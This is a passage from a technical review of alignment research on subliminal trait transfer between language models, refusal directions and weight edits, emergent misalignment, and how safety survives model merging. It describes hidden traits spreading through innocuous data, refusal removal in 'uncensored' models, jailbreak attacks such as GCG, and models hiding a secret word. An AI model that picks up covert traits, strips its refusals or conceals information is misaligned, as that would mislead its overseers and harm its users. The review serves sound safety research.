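They don't cancel if the teacher and the student have different links. If the teacher uses 3*a* + *b* and the student uses *a* − 2*b* + 5, both answers start at 4, but training the student to imitate an answer of 4.5 moves its (*a*, *b*) to (1.05, 0.9) and lowers its owl score to 2.85.

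The proof therefore uses the common starting weights twice. First, they make the starting outputs cancel. Otherwise, the student's error also includes the difference between the two untrained models, which dominates when τ is small. To leading order, the student's first step is then the same as if the teacher had never acquired the trait. Second, common starting weights give both models the same *J*(*x*). If the student's table is *K*(*x*) instead, the average of squares becomes an average of (*K*(*x*)τ)·(*J*(*x*)τ), which can have either sign.

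The theorem is also much narrower than the experiments. It covers one small step on the teacher's complete outputs, whereas the language models took many steps on sampled and filtered text. It guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, so it can't predict the rise from 12% to 60% for owls. In the main owl experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt, so strictly speaking there were no different weights for the student to move towards. Cloud and colleagues also got the same result with fine-tuned teachers, which fit the theorem better.

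*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the squared-error argument to a teacher trained for many steps. Part of the student's update keeps the form that can't be negative. The rest comes from the teacher's training on other examples and from the drift of both models' weights, and it may be negative.

### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

The argument doesn't involve language, so Cloud and colleagues tested it on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, plus extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same random starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise.

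The student learned to recognize digits without seeing a digit or a label, and with enough extra outputs it came close to the teacher's accuracy. The digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the teacher on digits changed those layers, which changed the extra outputs. When the student learned to match the extra outputs, its own hidden layers changed in a similar way. Its ten digit outputs still had their original random connections to the last hidden layer, but the teacher had started training with the same connections.

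A student with different random starting weights from the teacher's learned nothing useful about digits. Cloud and colleagues then trained such a student to match the extra outputs of the teacher's untrained network before the main experiment. This restored part of the effect. With three extra outputs, accuracy levelled off at around 37%, against 10% for guessing. The matching worked better with noise than with digit images, and it still worked when the student had more layers than the teacher, a different width or a different activation function.

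The derivation suggests why matching helps only partly. Matching makes the two starting outputs nearly cancel, which meets the first condition of the proof, but it doesn't give the two networks the same derivatives. The matching result is also the most worrying of these results in practice, because developers often train one model to imitate another. A model from a different family that has already imitated the teacher's base model might then also pick up the teacher's hidden traits.

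### Transfer without a common start

Tang and colleagues tested whether this transfer requires shared initialization and found that it doesn't. Most of their models came from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose members differ in controlled ways. They fine-tuned small base models to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had these teachers generate lists of numbers, and trained students on sets of 10,000 lists. Control students trained on lists from the same base model before fine-tuning.

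They repeated this with many training settings and counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student with the same pair of base models and the same animal. The last column of the table gives the median gain over the matched control, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
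| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialization, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data, but not initialization | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
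| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initialization" here means the random weights at the start of pretraining, except in the "same model" rows, where both models start from the same finished checkpoint.

The medians cover only the runs that beat every control. In the fourth row, 81% of the runs did not, so 0.8 points is the median gain among the other 19%, and the typical run had no clear gain. The Pythia medians also pool four animals in different proportions. For dogs alone, the median was 5.6 points when the models shared neither property and 3.3 when they shared only the data order, which reverses the ranking in the table.

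Even so, the transfer is real. In the Pythia condition where the models shared neither property, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control. When the treated and control labels were shuffled at random, more than 586 runs did so only 5% of the time. Cloud and colleagues could easily have missed an effect this small and irregular with five runs for each pair of GPT models. They found that mismatched models don't *reliably* transmit traits, which agrees with the Pythia results. The results are also consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer but doesn't prove that the condition is necessary.

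The importance of sharing random starting weights seems to depend on the model family. In Pythia, sharing them made transfer significantly stronger even when the data order differed, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference. The Pythia result is surprising because sharing random starting weights was not enough on its own to let image classifiers be merged by averaging their weights, and it had no detectable effect on which jailbreaks got past a model's refusals. In both families, transfer was by far the strongest when teacher and student started from the same finished checkpoint.

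However, a student closer to its teacher in training is not always affected more. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different points in the pretraining of a single Pythia model. Numbers generated by a teacher built on step 85,000 had more effect on students from later steps than on a student from step 85,000. Transmitting a preference and acquiring one appear to be separate abilities that develop at different times, so a model that fails to teach its own copy might still affect another model.

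In distillation on probabilities, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned, at each position, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from the teacher to a student built on a different model in 26 of 30 pairings, across sizes and families. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had more effect than one built on the student's own base model.

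But probabilities can reveal a trait directly. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many contexts, and the student is trained on that probability even if the word never appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer within one model and nearly eliminated it from the smaller to the larger of two Pythia models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also cross between models when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings, but answers to such prompts have more room for content that any model could interpret.

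A developer who wants to avoid passing on a trait could distil the model into a freshly initialized network, as some methods for removing knowledge do. That should make hidden transfer much weaker, but these results show that it can still occur.

### Where the signal sits in the data

Number lists from a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats must differ somehow, or their students would turn out the same. An early proposal was that certain numbers and animals are coupled inside the model, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the preference still passed to students when the training data left out such coupled numbers.

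Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, an owl teacher's most likely next token after "412, 87," might be 3, while a cat teacher's might be 5. Only these positions carry information about which teacher the student is imitating. According to the summary of their finding in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these positions out of the student's loss removes most of the transfer.

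Tang and colleagues tested the simpler possibility that the signal lies in how often each number occurs. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then replaced every number in the unbiased base model's lists with a random draw at those frequencies. This removed any dependence on the prompt or on the preceding numbers. The artificial lists produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

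In GPT-4.1 nano, by contrast, Cloud and colleagues greatly weakened the effect by shuffling the numbers, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order. How much of the signal lies in simple frequencies therefore differs between models, and the small base models may be an easy case. The frequency and divergence-token explanations are also compatible, because a difference in frequency is the sum of many positions at which the teachers produce different tokens.

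### What the student learns from it

Neither account explains how training on skewed numbers produces a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering direction. They computed a teacher vector by averaging the change that a system prompt such as "You love cats" makes to a model's activations, and a student vector by measuring how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations. The two vectors became increasingly aligned during training.

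They also changed the vectors to see whether the trait depended on them. When they kept the system prompt but removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the data lost nearly all of its effect. When they added the vector to a model with no system prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. Undoing the trained student's shift along the student vector removed more than half of the trait.

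This would also explain how a teacher can transmit a trait when its weights are identical to the student's. The teacher's system prompt acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the activations, and fine-tuning can build a similar addition into the student's weights. The vector changes both what the model writes about cats and, for reasons peculiar to that model, which numbers it writes. The student can therefore learn the vector from the numbers and acquire the preference too.

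The proposal makes two predictions that held up reasonably well. The first is that a trait should not transfer if steering with its vector can't produce it. Across 16 animals, the strength of steering correlated with the strength of transfer at 0.75, and four animals that steering could not induce did not transfer. The second is that one model's vectors should be of little use for explaining another model's numbers. Adding a Qwen model's own vectors made it better at predicting a biased Qwen teacher's numbers, whereas an OLMo model's vectors made it worse at predicting them.

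*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found a learned steering vector in students whose teachers had been steered with a vector, but not in students whose teachers had only a system prompt, although both sets of students acquired the preference. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues on a central point. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to describe each animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a steering vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers and failed. The two teams mostly used different models, too.

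The comparison by Zhao and Zhong gives some support to both sides of the explanation. Across twelve experiments with one Qwen model, they correlated the transfer from each trait to every other with several possible predictors. Transfer correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 with the effect of steering with the teacher's vector, and at 0.28 to 0.72 with similarity in the frequencies of the teachers' outputs. Measures based on coupled numbers and animals were much worse predictors.

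In their other main experiment, Hadley and Gultepe tested why the signal is so specific to one model. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened transfer if the link between owls and numbers reflected something the model had learned about the world. The link seems to depend largely on accidental features of the weights, which copies of a model share and unrelated models mostly don't. Since some preferences pass between separately trained models, a smaller part of the link may come from associations that similar training data produce in any model.

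Findings also differ on how the training method affects transfer. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent, though plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. So neither adapters nor Adam is strictly necessary, but a developer who fully fine-tunes a larger model may see a much weaker effect than in the owl experiments.

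## Is safety stored in a part of the weights that can be singled out?

In subliminal learning, a trait passes to a model without anyone having to know which weights carry it, but a developer who wants to transfer safety deliberately would prefer to know. If safety occupied a separate part of the weights, and the same part in every related model, the developer could copy that part, protect it from later fine-tuning, or check it for damage. The best evidence for such a part comes from models' activations.

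### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference:

*r* = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless ones.

Adding the direction *r* to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests too, so the direction can cause refusals and doesn't just accompany them.

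The refusal direction comes from post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computed the refusal vector for each released stage of an OLMo model. The base model hardly ever refused, and its vector had almost no effect. The vector became effective after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages barely changed its direction. Even so, the base model seems to determine where the direction will lie. Chang and colleagues found nearly identical refusal directions in models that shared a pretrained base but learned to refuse in separate runs.

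A parent model's refusal direction can also work in a fine-tuned version. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction of Llama-2-7b-chat and wrote it into a version fine-tuned on medical data. The harmful-response rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8% on one set of adversarial prompts. Against GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimized string to the request, it fell from 31% to 4%. On another set of prompts, the rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

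Later work found more than one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model's activations can represent a request as harmful even while the model answers it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models trained with its method each had four to six directions that could induce refusal alone. Adding any one of them lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered to below 80%.

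Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to asking for missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and only the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. A developer who transfers such a direction transfers a tendency to refuse, but not the ability to tell which requests to refuse.

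### Writing a direction into the weights

Steering adds a vector every time the model runs. To make the change permanent, a developer can edit the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers. Let *W* be one of these matrices and *d* the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The strengthening edit is

*W*′ = *W* + *a* *d* *d*ᵀ*W*, with *a* > 0.

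If the original output for an input *x* is *y* = *Wx*, the new output is

*W*′*x* = *y* + *a*(*d*ᵀ*y*)*d*.

The number *d*ᵀ*y* measures how far *y* points along *d*. The edit multiplies this number by 1 + *a* and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. If *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = 0.5, the output (2, 1) has a component of 2 along *d*, which the edit raises to 3. The output (1, −1) has a component of −0.2, which becomes −0.3. The edit therefore enlarges differences along *d* that the layer already produces, and it has no effect on a matrix whose outputs have no component along *d*. Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of *d*, so the edit fits in a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

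*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested a slightly different edit, *W* + *a* *d* *m*ᵀ, where *m* is the average of *W*'s rows. Since *m*ᵀ*x* equals the average of the entries of *y*, the edit adds a push along *d* that doesn't depend on how far *y* already points in that direction. The formula doesn't guarantee that the push is positive, or that it is larger for harmful requests, so the evidence for the edit comes from the tests. With directions computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, four of the nine models tested changed as follows. The last column gives harmful-response rates on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

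| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harmful responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |

Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than half a point in five of the nine models, and by 1.4 points at most. Refusals of harmless requests increased most in the smallest Qwen model. Three of the four models in the table still answered more than a third of the jailbreaks, although they refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

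Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small weight changes and small steering changes affect a feed-forward layer in closely related ways. But editing the layer's output matrix changes only the layer's own output, while steering after the layer also shifts what the residual stream carries past it.

A shift in activations also doesn't identify the weights that cause it. Requiring a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to produce a particular shift on one input sets 4,096 conditions on 16.8 million weights, so a huge number of edits would satisfy them. A clear direction in the activations could therefore come from weights spread all over the network.

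### A common direction for misalignment

Refusal is only one part of safety. A model with emergent misalignment may give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question, which even a safe model would have no reason to refuse. If misalignment also had a common direction, the case for a shared location would be stronger.

In a 2025 study that Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different narrow datasets. The direction separating misaligned from aligned answers was similar across these models, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing this direction throughout one model cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

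Nadaf looked for the origin of this similarity in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a small subspace. Keeping the activations out of this subspace during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. It may have lost the ability to represent any such character, but Nadaf did not test this.

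Restricting the weight updates in the same way had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, against 26.7%). Three edits to the weights after training also failed to remove the misaligned tendency. At least in this one model, finding a subspace that mattered a great deal in the activations did not help identify which weight changes to block.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after replacing five heads' contributions with the original model's.

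| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the models. These are large effects, but the test used only nine questions, and a good deal of misalignment remained in the medical model.

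All three datasets also consist of advice, which may explain much of the similarity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on more varied data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format accounts for part of this difference. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code.

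A direction taken from one misaligned model may not repair another, and removing it can make the other model worse. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found separate directions for different domains and no single vector for "evilness". Models trained from the same checkpoint can share a direction, but whether they do depends on the training data.

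### Reading an update with the base model as the key

Directions in a base model can also help to interpret what a fine-tune has learned. A LoRA update writes into the base model's residual stream, so the base model's own representations of words can serve as a key. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses this to find the hidden preferences of students trained on lists of numbers:

1. Run the base model on short phrases that end in a candidate word *w*, such as "This is a cat", and average its activations at that word.
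2. Subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction *u*.
3. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, take the student's update Δ*W*, and compute the word's score, *s*(*w*) = Σ ‖*u*ᵀΔ*W*‖², by summing over these matrices.
4. Rank all the candidates by score.

Suppose an update is a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 1). The direction for "cat" is (1, 0), which selects the first row, and the direction for "dog" is (0, 1), which selects the second. Each word's score is the squared length of its row, so "cat" scores 3² + 4² = 25 and "dog" scores 0² + 1² = 1. The update therefore changes the output mostly along the "cat" direction.

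The test covered 30 students, each with a preference for one of three animals or three colours, and used 12,688 English words as candidates. The right word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. The wrong words that came first were close in meaning to the right ones: "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one student that preferred teal. When the choice was among 30 animals or colours, the method picked the right one for 25 students. Ranking the options by the student's own answers picked the right one for at most 17.

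Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no hidden trait, so a further test compared each student's scores with those of ten neutral students. This comparison separated students with a hidden trait from those without one almost perfectly.

Many different pairs of matrices in a LoRA adapter give the same product, as with the paired matrices inside an attention head. The word scores avoid this ambiguity because they use the product. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) convert every adapter to one standard form and train a second network on the results. This network can predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the base model.

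Rules may be harder than preferences to read from the weights. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters trained to act in a text-based household environment, some of them with a hidden rule. Words from the rule stood out in the main directions of the weight update, but they stood out just as much in an adapter without the rule. Comparing the models' activations did isolate the rule. The rule word "inventory" ranked first for the adapter trained with that rule and 447th and 5,113th for two others, although the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results.

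Refusing harmful requests is more like following a rule than having a favourite animal. The word score also squares its terms, so an update and its exact opposite get the same score. The score could therefore show that an update concerns refusal, but not whether it strengthens or weakens refusal.

### Evidence against a separate region

An update can contain a trace of safety even if no part of it contains only safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety-only part in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions that account for most of the delta between the base and aligned models. If these directions are specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should change the weights mainly along them, and harmless fine-tuning should not.

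In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then kept only the part of the update that lay in a chosen subspace. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on school mathematics, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The middle columns use subspaces with half of the possible directions.

| Model | Before this fine-tuning | Main alignment directions | Random directions | Whole update |
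|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

Keeping the main alignment directions preserved more of the harm than keeping random directions did, but in the two smaller models it also preserved more of the mathematical accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect. In the 7B model, however, harmfulness rose further with no extra gain in accuracy, so a modest component specific to safety remains possible. When they removed the main alignment directions instead, accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

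They also compared the main directions of different weight updates. Alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so a region of the weights devoted to safety should appear in both updates. However, the harmful fine-tuning update overlapped most with the one from mathematics fine-tuning. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with the activations for mathematics problems.

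Attempts to pick out individual safety weights run into a related difficulty. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for doing this, each with several sets of harmful requests. For three of the methods, they could measure agreement across ten sets. They divided the number of components a method selected with all ten sets by the number it selected with at least one. They then repeated the measurement after excluding components that also matter for harmless requests.

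| What the method selects | Agreement | After excluding components used for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by effect on the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth method selects whole layers. Its first stage gave consistent results, but Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is meant to identify the exact layers.

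This measure is strict because a weight counts as shared only if all ten sets select it. In one Llama model, the agreement was 0.29 when each set selected the top 1% of weights, whereas ten random selections of that size would share almost none. So the sets have a common core, but its boundary depends on the data used to find it, and much of it is also used for ordinary requests.

Even a compact change may not be specific to safety. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared the activations of base and aligned models on 200 harmful requests and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the difference. Many such comparisons give the aligned model a chat template and the base model plain text, which inflates the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. With the same template for both, the counts were 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, 17 for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for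 Qwen-2.5-7B, out of several thousand possible directions.

Ordinary contrasts, such as English against French or questions against statements, need only 1.9 to 2.7 times as many directions, so this concentration is less unusual than it looks. Much of it also comes from an average shift that alignment causes even on harmless requests. After subtracting that shift, Nakamura found a leading direction whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Alignment does change the model along the refusal direction, but most of the change is in other directions.

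### Which findings conflict

The refusal direction is compatible with the overlapping activations, as four points in a plane show. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two harmless ones have (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Each pair spans the whole plane and varies most along the second axis, so a comparison of subspaces finds complete overlap. The first coordinate still separates the pairs perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues measured this kind of overlap, which doesn't rule out a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Their broader conclusion, that safety is not linearly separable, does conflict with the work on refusal directions if it covers refusal. On that point, the steering experiments are stronger evidence.

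The claim of a universal misalignment direction conflicts with the near-zero and negative cosines that Li, Dai and colleagues measured. Both sets of results fit the weaker claim that fine-tunes of one checkpoint on similar kinds of data tend to share a direction. Findings about safety regions in the weights also conflict. If such a region were a property of the model, different sets of harmful requests should identify the same weights, but so far they haven't.

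These disputes matter more for some uses than for others. Low-rank safety repair needs only a small weight change that restores refusals, even if that change overlaps with weights used for other tasks. A safety basin, a neighbourhood of weights in which an aligned model stays safe, could also exist without any separate safety weights. However, freezing a supposed safety region during fine-tuning requires knowing which weights to freeze, and the evidence that they can be identified is the weakest.

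## Does safety survive merging?

Merging two fine-tunes of the same instruct model keeps the weight change from refusal training, but the merged model may still lose the refusals. A merged model can lose most of a safety behaviour while keeping nine tenths of the weight change that produced it, and it can lose a harmful behaviour in the same way. Whether a behaviour survives depends largely on what the other parent has learned.

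### One unsafe parent

The best-known early warning that merging models can make them less safe is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, published by Hasan Hammoud and colleagues in 2024. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hammoud's team merged specialist models into an aligned one without special precautions, and the result was less safe. The team measured safety by using a classifier to judge answers to a fixed set of prompts. To fix the problem, they generated synthetic safety data and optimized the merge on it, a process that must be repeated for every new combination of models.

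Ma and colleagues measured how much one parent can damage a merged model's safety. They added one of two deltas to instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. One delta came from harmless training on mathematics, and the other from a public "uncensored" version with its refusal direction removed. Using four merging methods and five strengths, from 0.2 to 1, they made 120 merged models. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both classified it as harmful.

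Before merging, Qwen answered 20% of the harmful requests, Llama 17% and Mistral 48%. The uncensored delta raised the rate steadily as its strength increased, up to 61% in Qwen and 54% in Llama. The mathematics delta did no harm in these two models. Their rates appeared to fall, to as low as 9% and 7%, largely because of a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. In Mistral, which refused least to begin with, both deltas raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%, and the mathematics delta did about as much damage as the uncensored one.

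Merging in a parent trained on harmless data can still make a model less safe. Even in Qwen, a delta from general instruction-following data raised the harmful-response rate from 20% to 28%.

The choice of merging method hardly mattered. Results from all four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other, probably because each merge added only one delta, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve.

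These figures also show that a weaker unsafe delta removes fewer refusals. At strength 0.6, the uncensored delta had about 63% of its largest effect in Qwen, roughly in proportion to its strength, but only 37% in Llama. Emergent misalignment fades much faster than the loss of refusals, at least when the other parent doesn't share it.

### When both parents are misaligned

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used public LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Both kinds cause emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà mixed two adapters, *A* and *B*, on the same instruct model, with λ as *B*'s share of the mix. In the main experiments with a benign *B*, they first rescaled *B* to match *A*'s size in every part of the network, so that λ measured how far *B* diluted *A*.

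The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging. With a benign partner, the percentages are relative to the original misaligned model's rate. With a misaligned partner, they are relative to the weighted average of the two parents' rates. For example, if the parents gave misaligned answers 30% and 20% of the time, an equal mix that kept 96% of their average rate would give misaligned answers 24% of the time.

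| Partner's share, λ | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters kept between 83% and 96% of the expected misalignment at every setting. The adapters had different narrow training, so each narrow behaviour came from only one of them, but both contributed to the broad misalignment.

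In an equal mix with a benign partner, only about 1% of the misalignment remained, whereas proportional dilution would have left half. A modest reduction in the strength of the harmful delta was enough to remove most of its broad effect.

Both misaligned parents were trained on bad advice, so the result of merging them may depend on how similar they are. Two models misaligned by less similar data, such as medical advice and insecure code, might partly dilute each other's misalignment, since Li, Dai and colleagues found their internal directions nearly unrelated. Zhou and Rodolà did not test such a pair.

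### The narrow harm lasts longer

When a misaligned adapter is merged with a benign one, the broad misalignment disappears before the narrow harm that caused it. Zhou and Rodolà measured both with matched sets of eight questions, one set general and the other in the adapter's own field. In Qwen with the bad-medical adapter, merging in 40% of a benign adapter left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the narrow harm.

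If the original model gave harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, this merge would reduce those rates to 3% and about 22%. A developer who tested only general questions might conclude that the merge had repaired the model and miss the remaining harmful medical answers.

The pattern held across both adapters and both model families. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two kinds of harm at seven mixing weights for each of four misaligned models. The narrow harm lasted significantly longer in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment never did. The other six were unclear, mostly at very light mixing, when little had faded, or at heavy mixing, when both were nearly gone. Merging the Llama models with two other benign partners, trained for mathematics and retrieval, gave the same pattern. Changing the judge's cut-off for a misaligned answer didn't reverse the pattern.

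The narrow behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly in the weights. Zhou and Rodolà kept random subsets of a harmful delta's entries, without merging in a partner, and a larger share of the narrow behaviour than of the broad one survived in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the entries kept, around 30% of the narrow behaviour remained in Qwen and 20% in Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad behaviour.

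They argue that a partner destroys the broad behaviour by changing the delta's direction, and that size isn't the explanation. But a weaker delta may be enough to explain most of the loss in their own figures. Keeping a random half of the delta's entries, if they are not scaled up, halves the delta on average, much as an equal merge does. In Qwen, keeping a random 75% of the entries left 48% of the broad misalignment, and mixing in 25% of a benign adapter left 51%. Keeping a random half left 1%, the same as an equal mix.

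The merging rule mattered more here than in the tests on refusal, because these merges combined two deltas. With a 10% share for the benign partner, linear merging kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment, DARE kept 86% and TIES kept 48%. TIES also kept less of the narrow behaviour than linear merging did (66% against 85%), so it weakens fine-tuned behaviour in general rather than selectively removing misalignment.

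In practice, nobody has to rescale the partner before merging. Without rescaling, the mathematics adapter gave the same pattern as before, but the retrieval adapter removed both kinds of harm at a share of only 10%. A benign partner can therefore make a harmful model much safer, but we can't tell from the mixing weight alone whether it has.

All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters. Merging full models also changes the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), the normalization layers and the output layer, which these adapters did not change. It is not known whether the broad misalignment would still fade first in that case.

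### Abilities that the parents don't have

Zhou and Rodolà's third result concerns an ability that appears only after joint training. They tested activation oracles, which are adapters that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One parent was trained to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the system prompt that produced them. A third oracle was trained on both tasks.

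None of the three had been trained to extract a secret word from a model fine-tuned to conceal it. The joint oracle still found the word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent found it more than 9.5% of the time. Every merge of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability, after correcting for lucky guesses, but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

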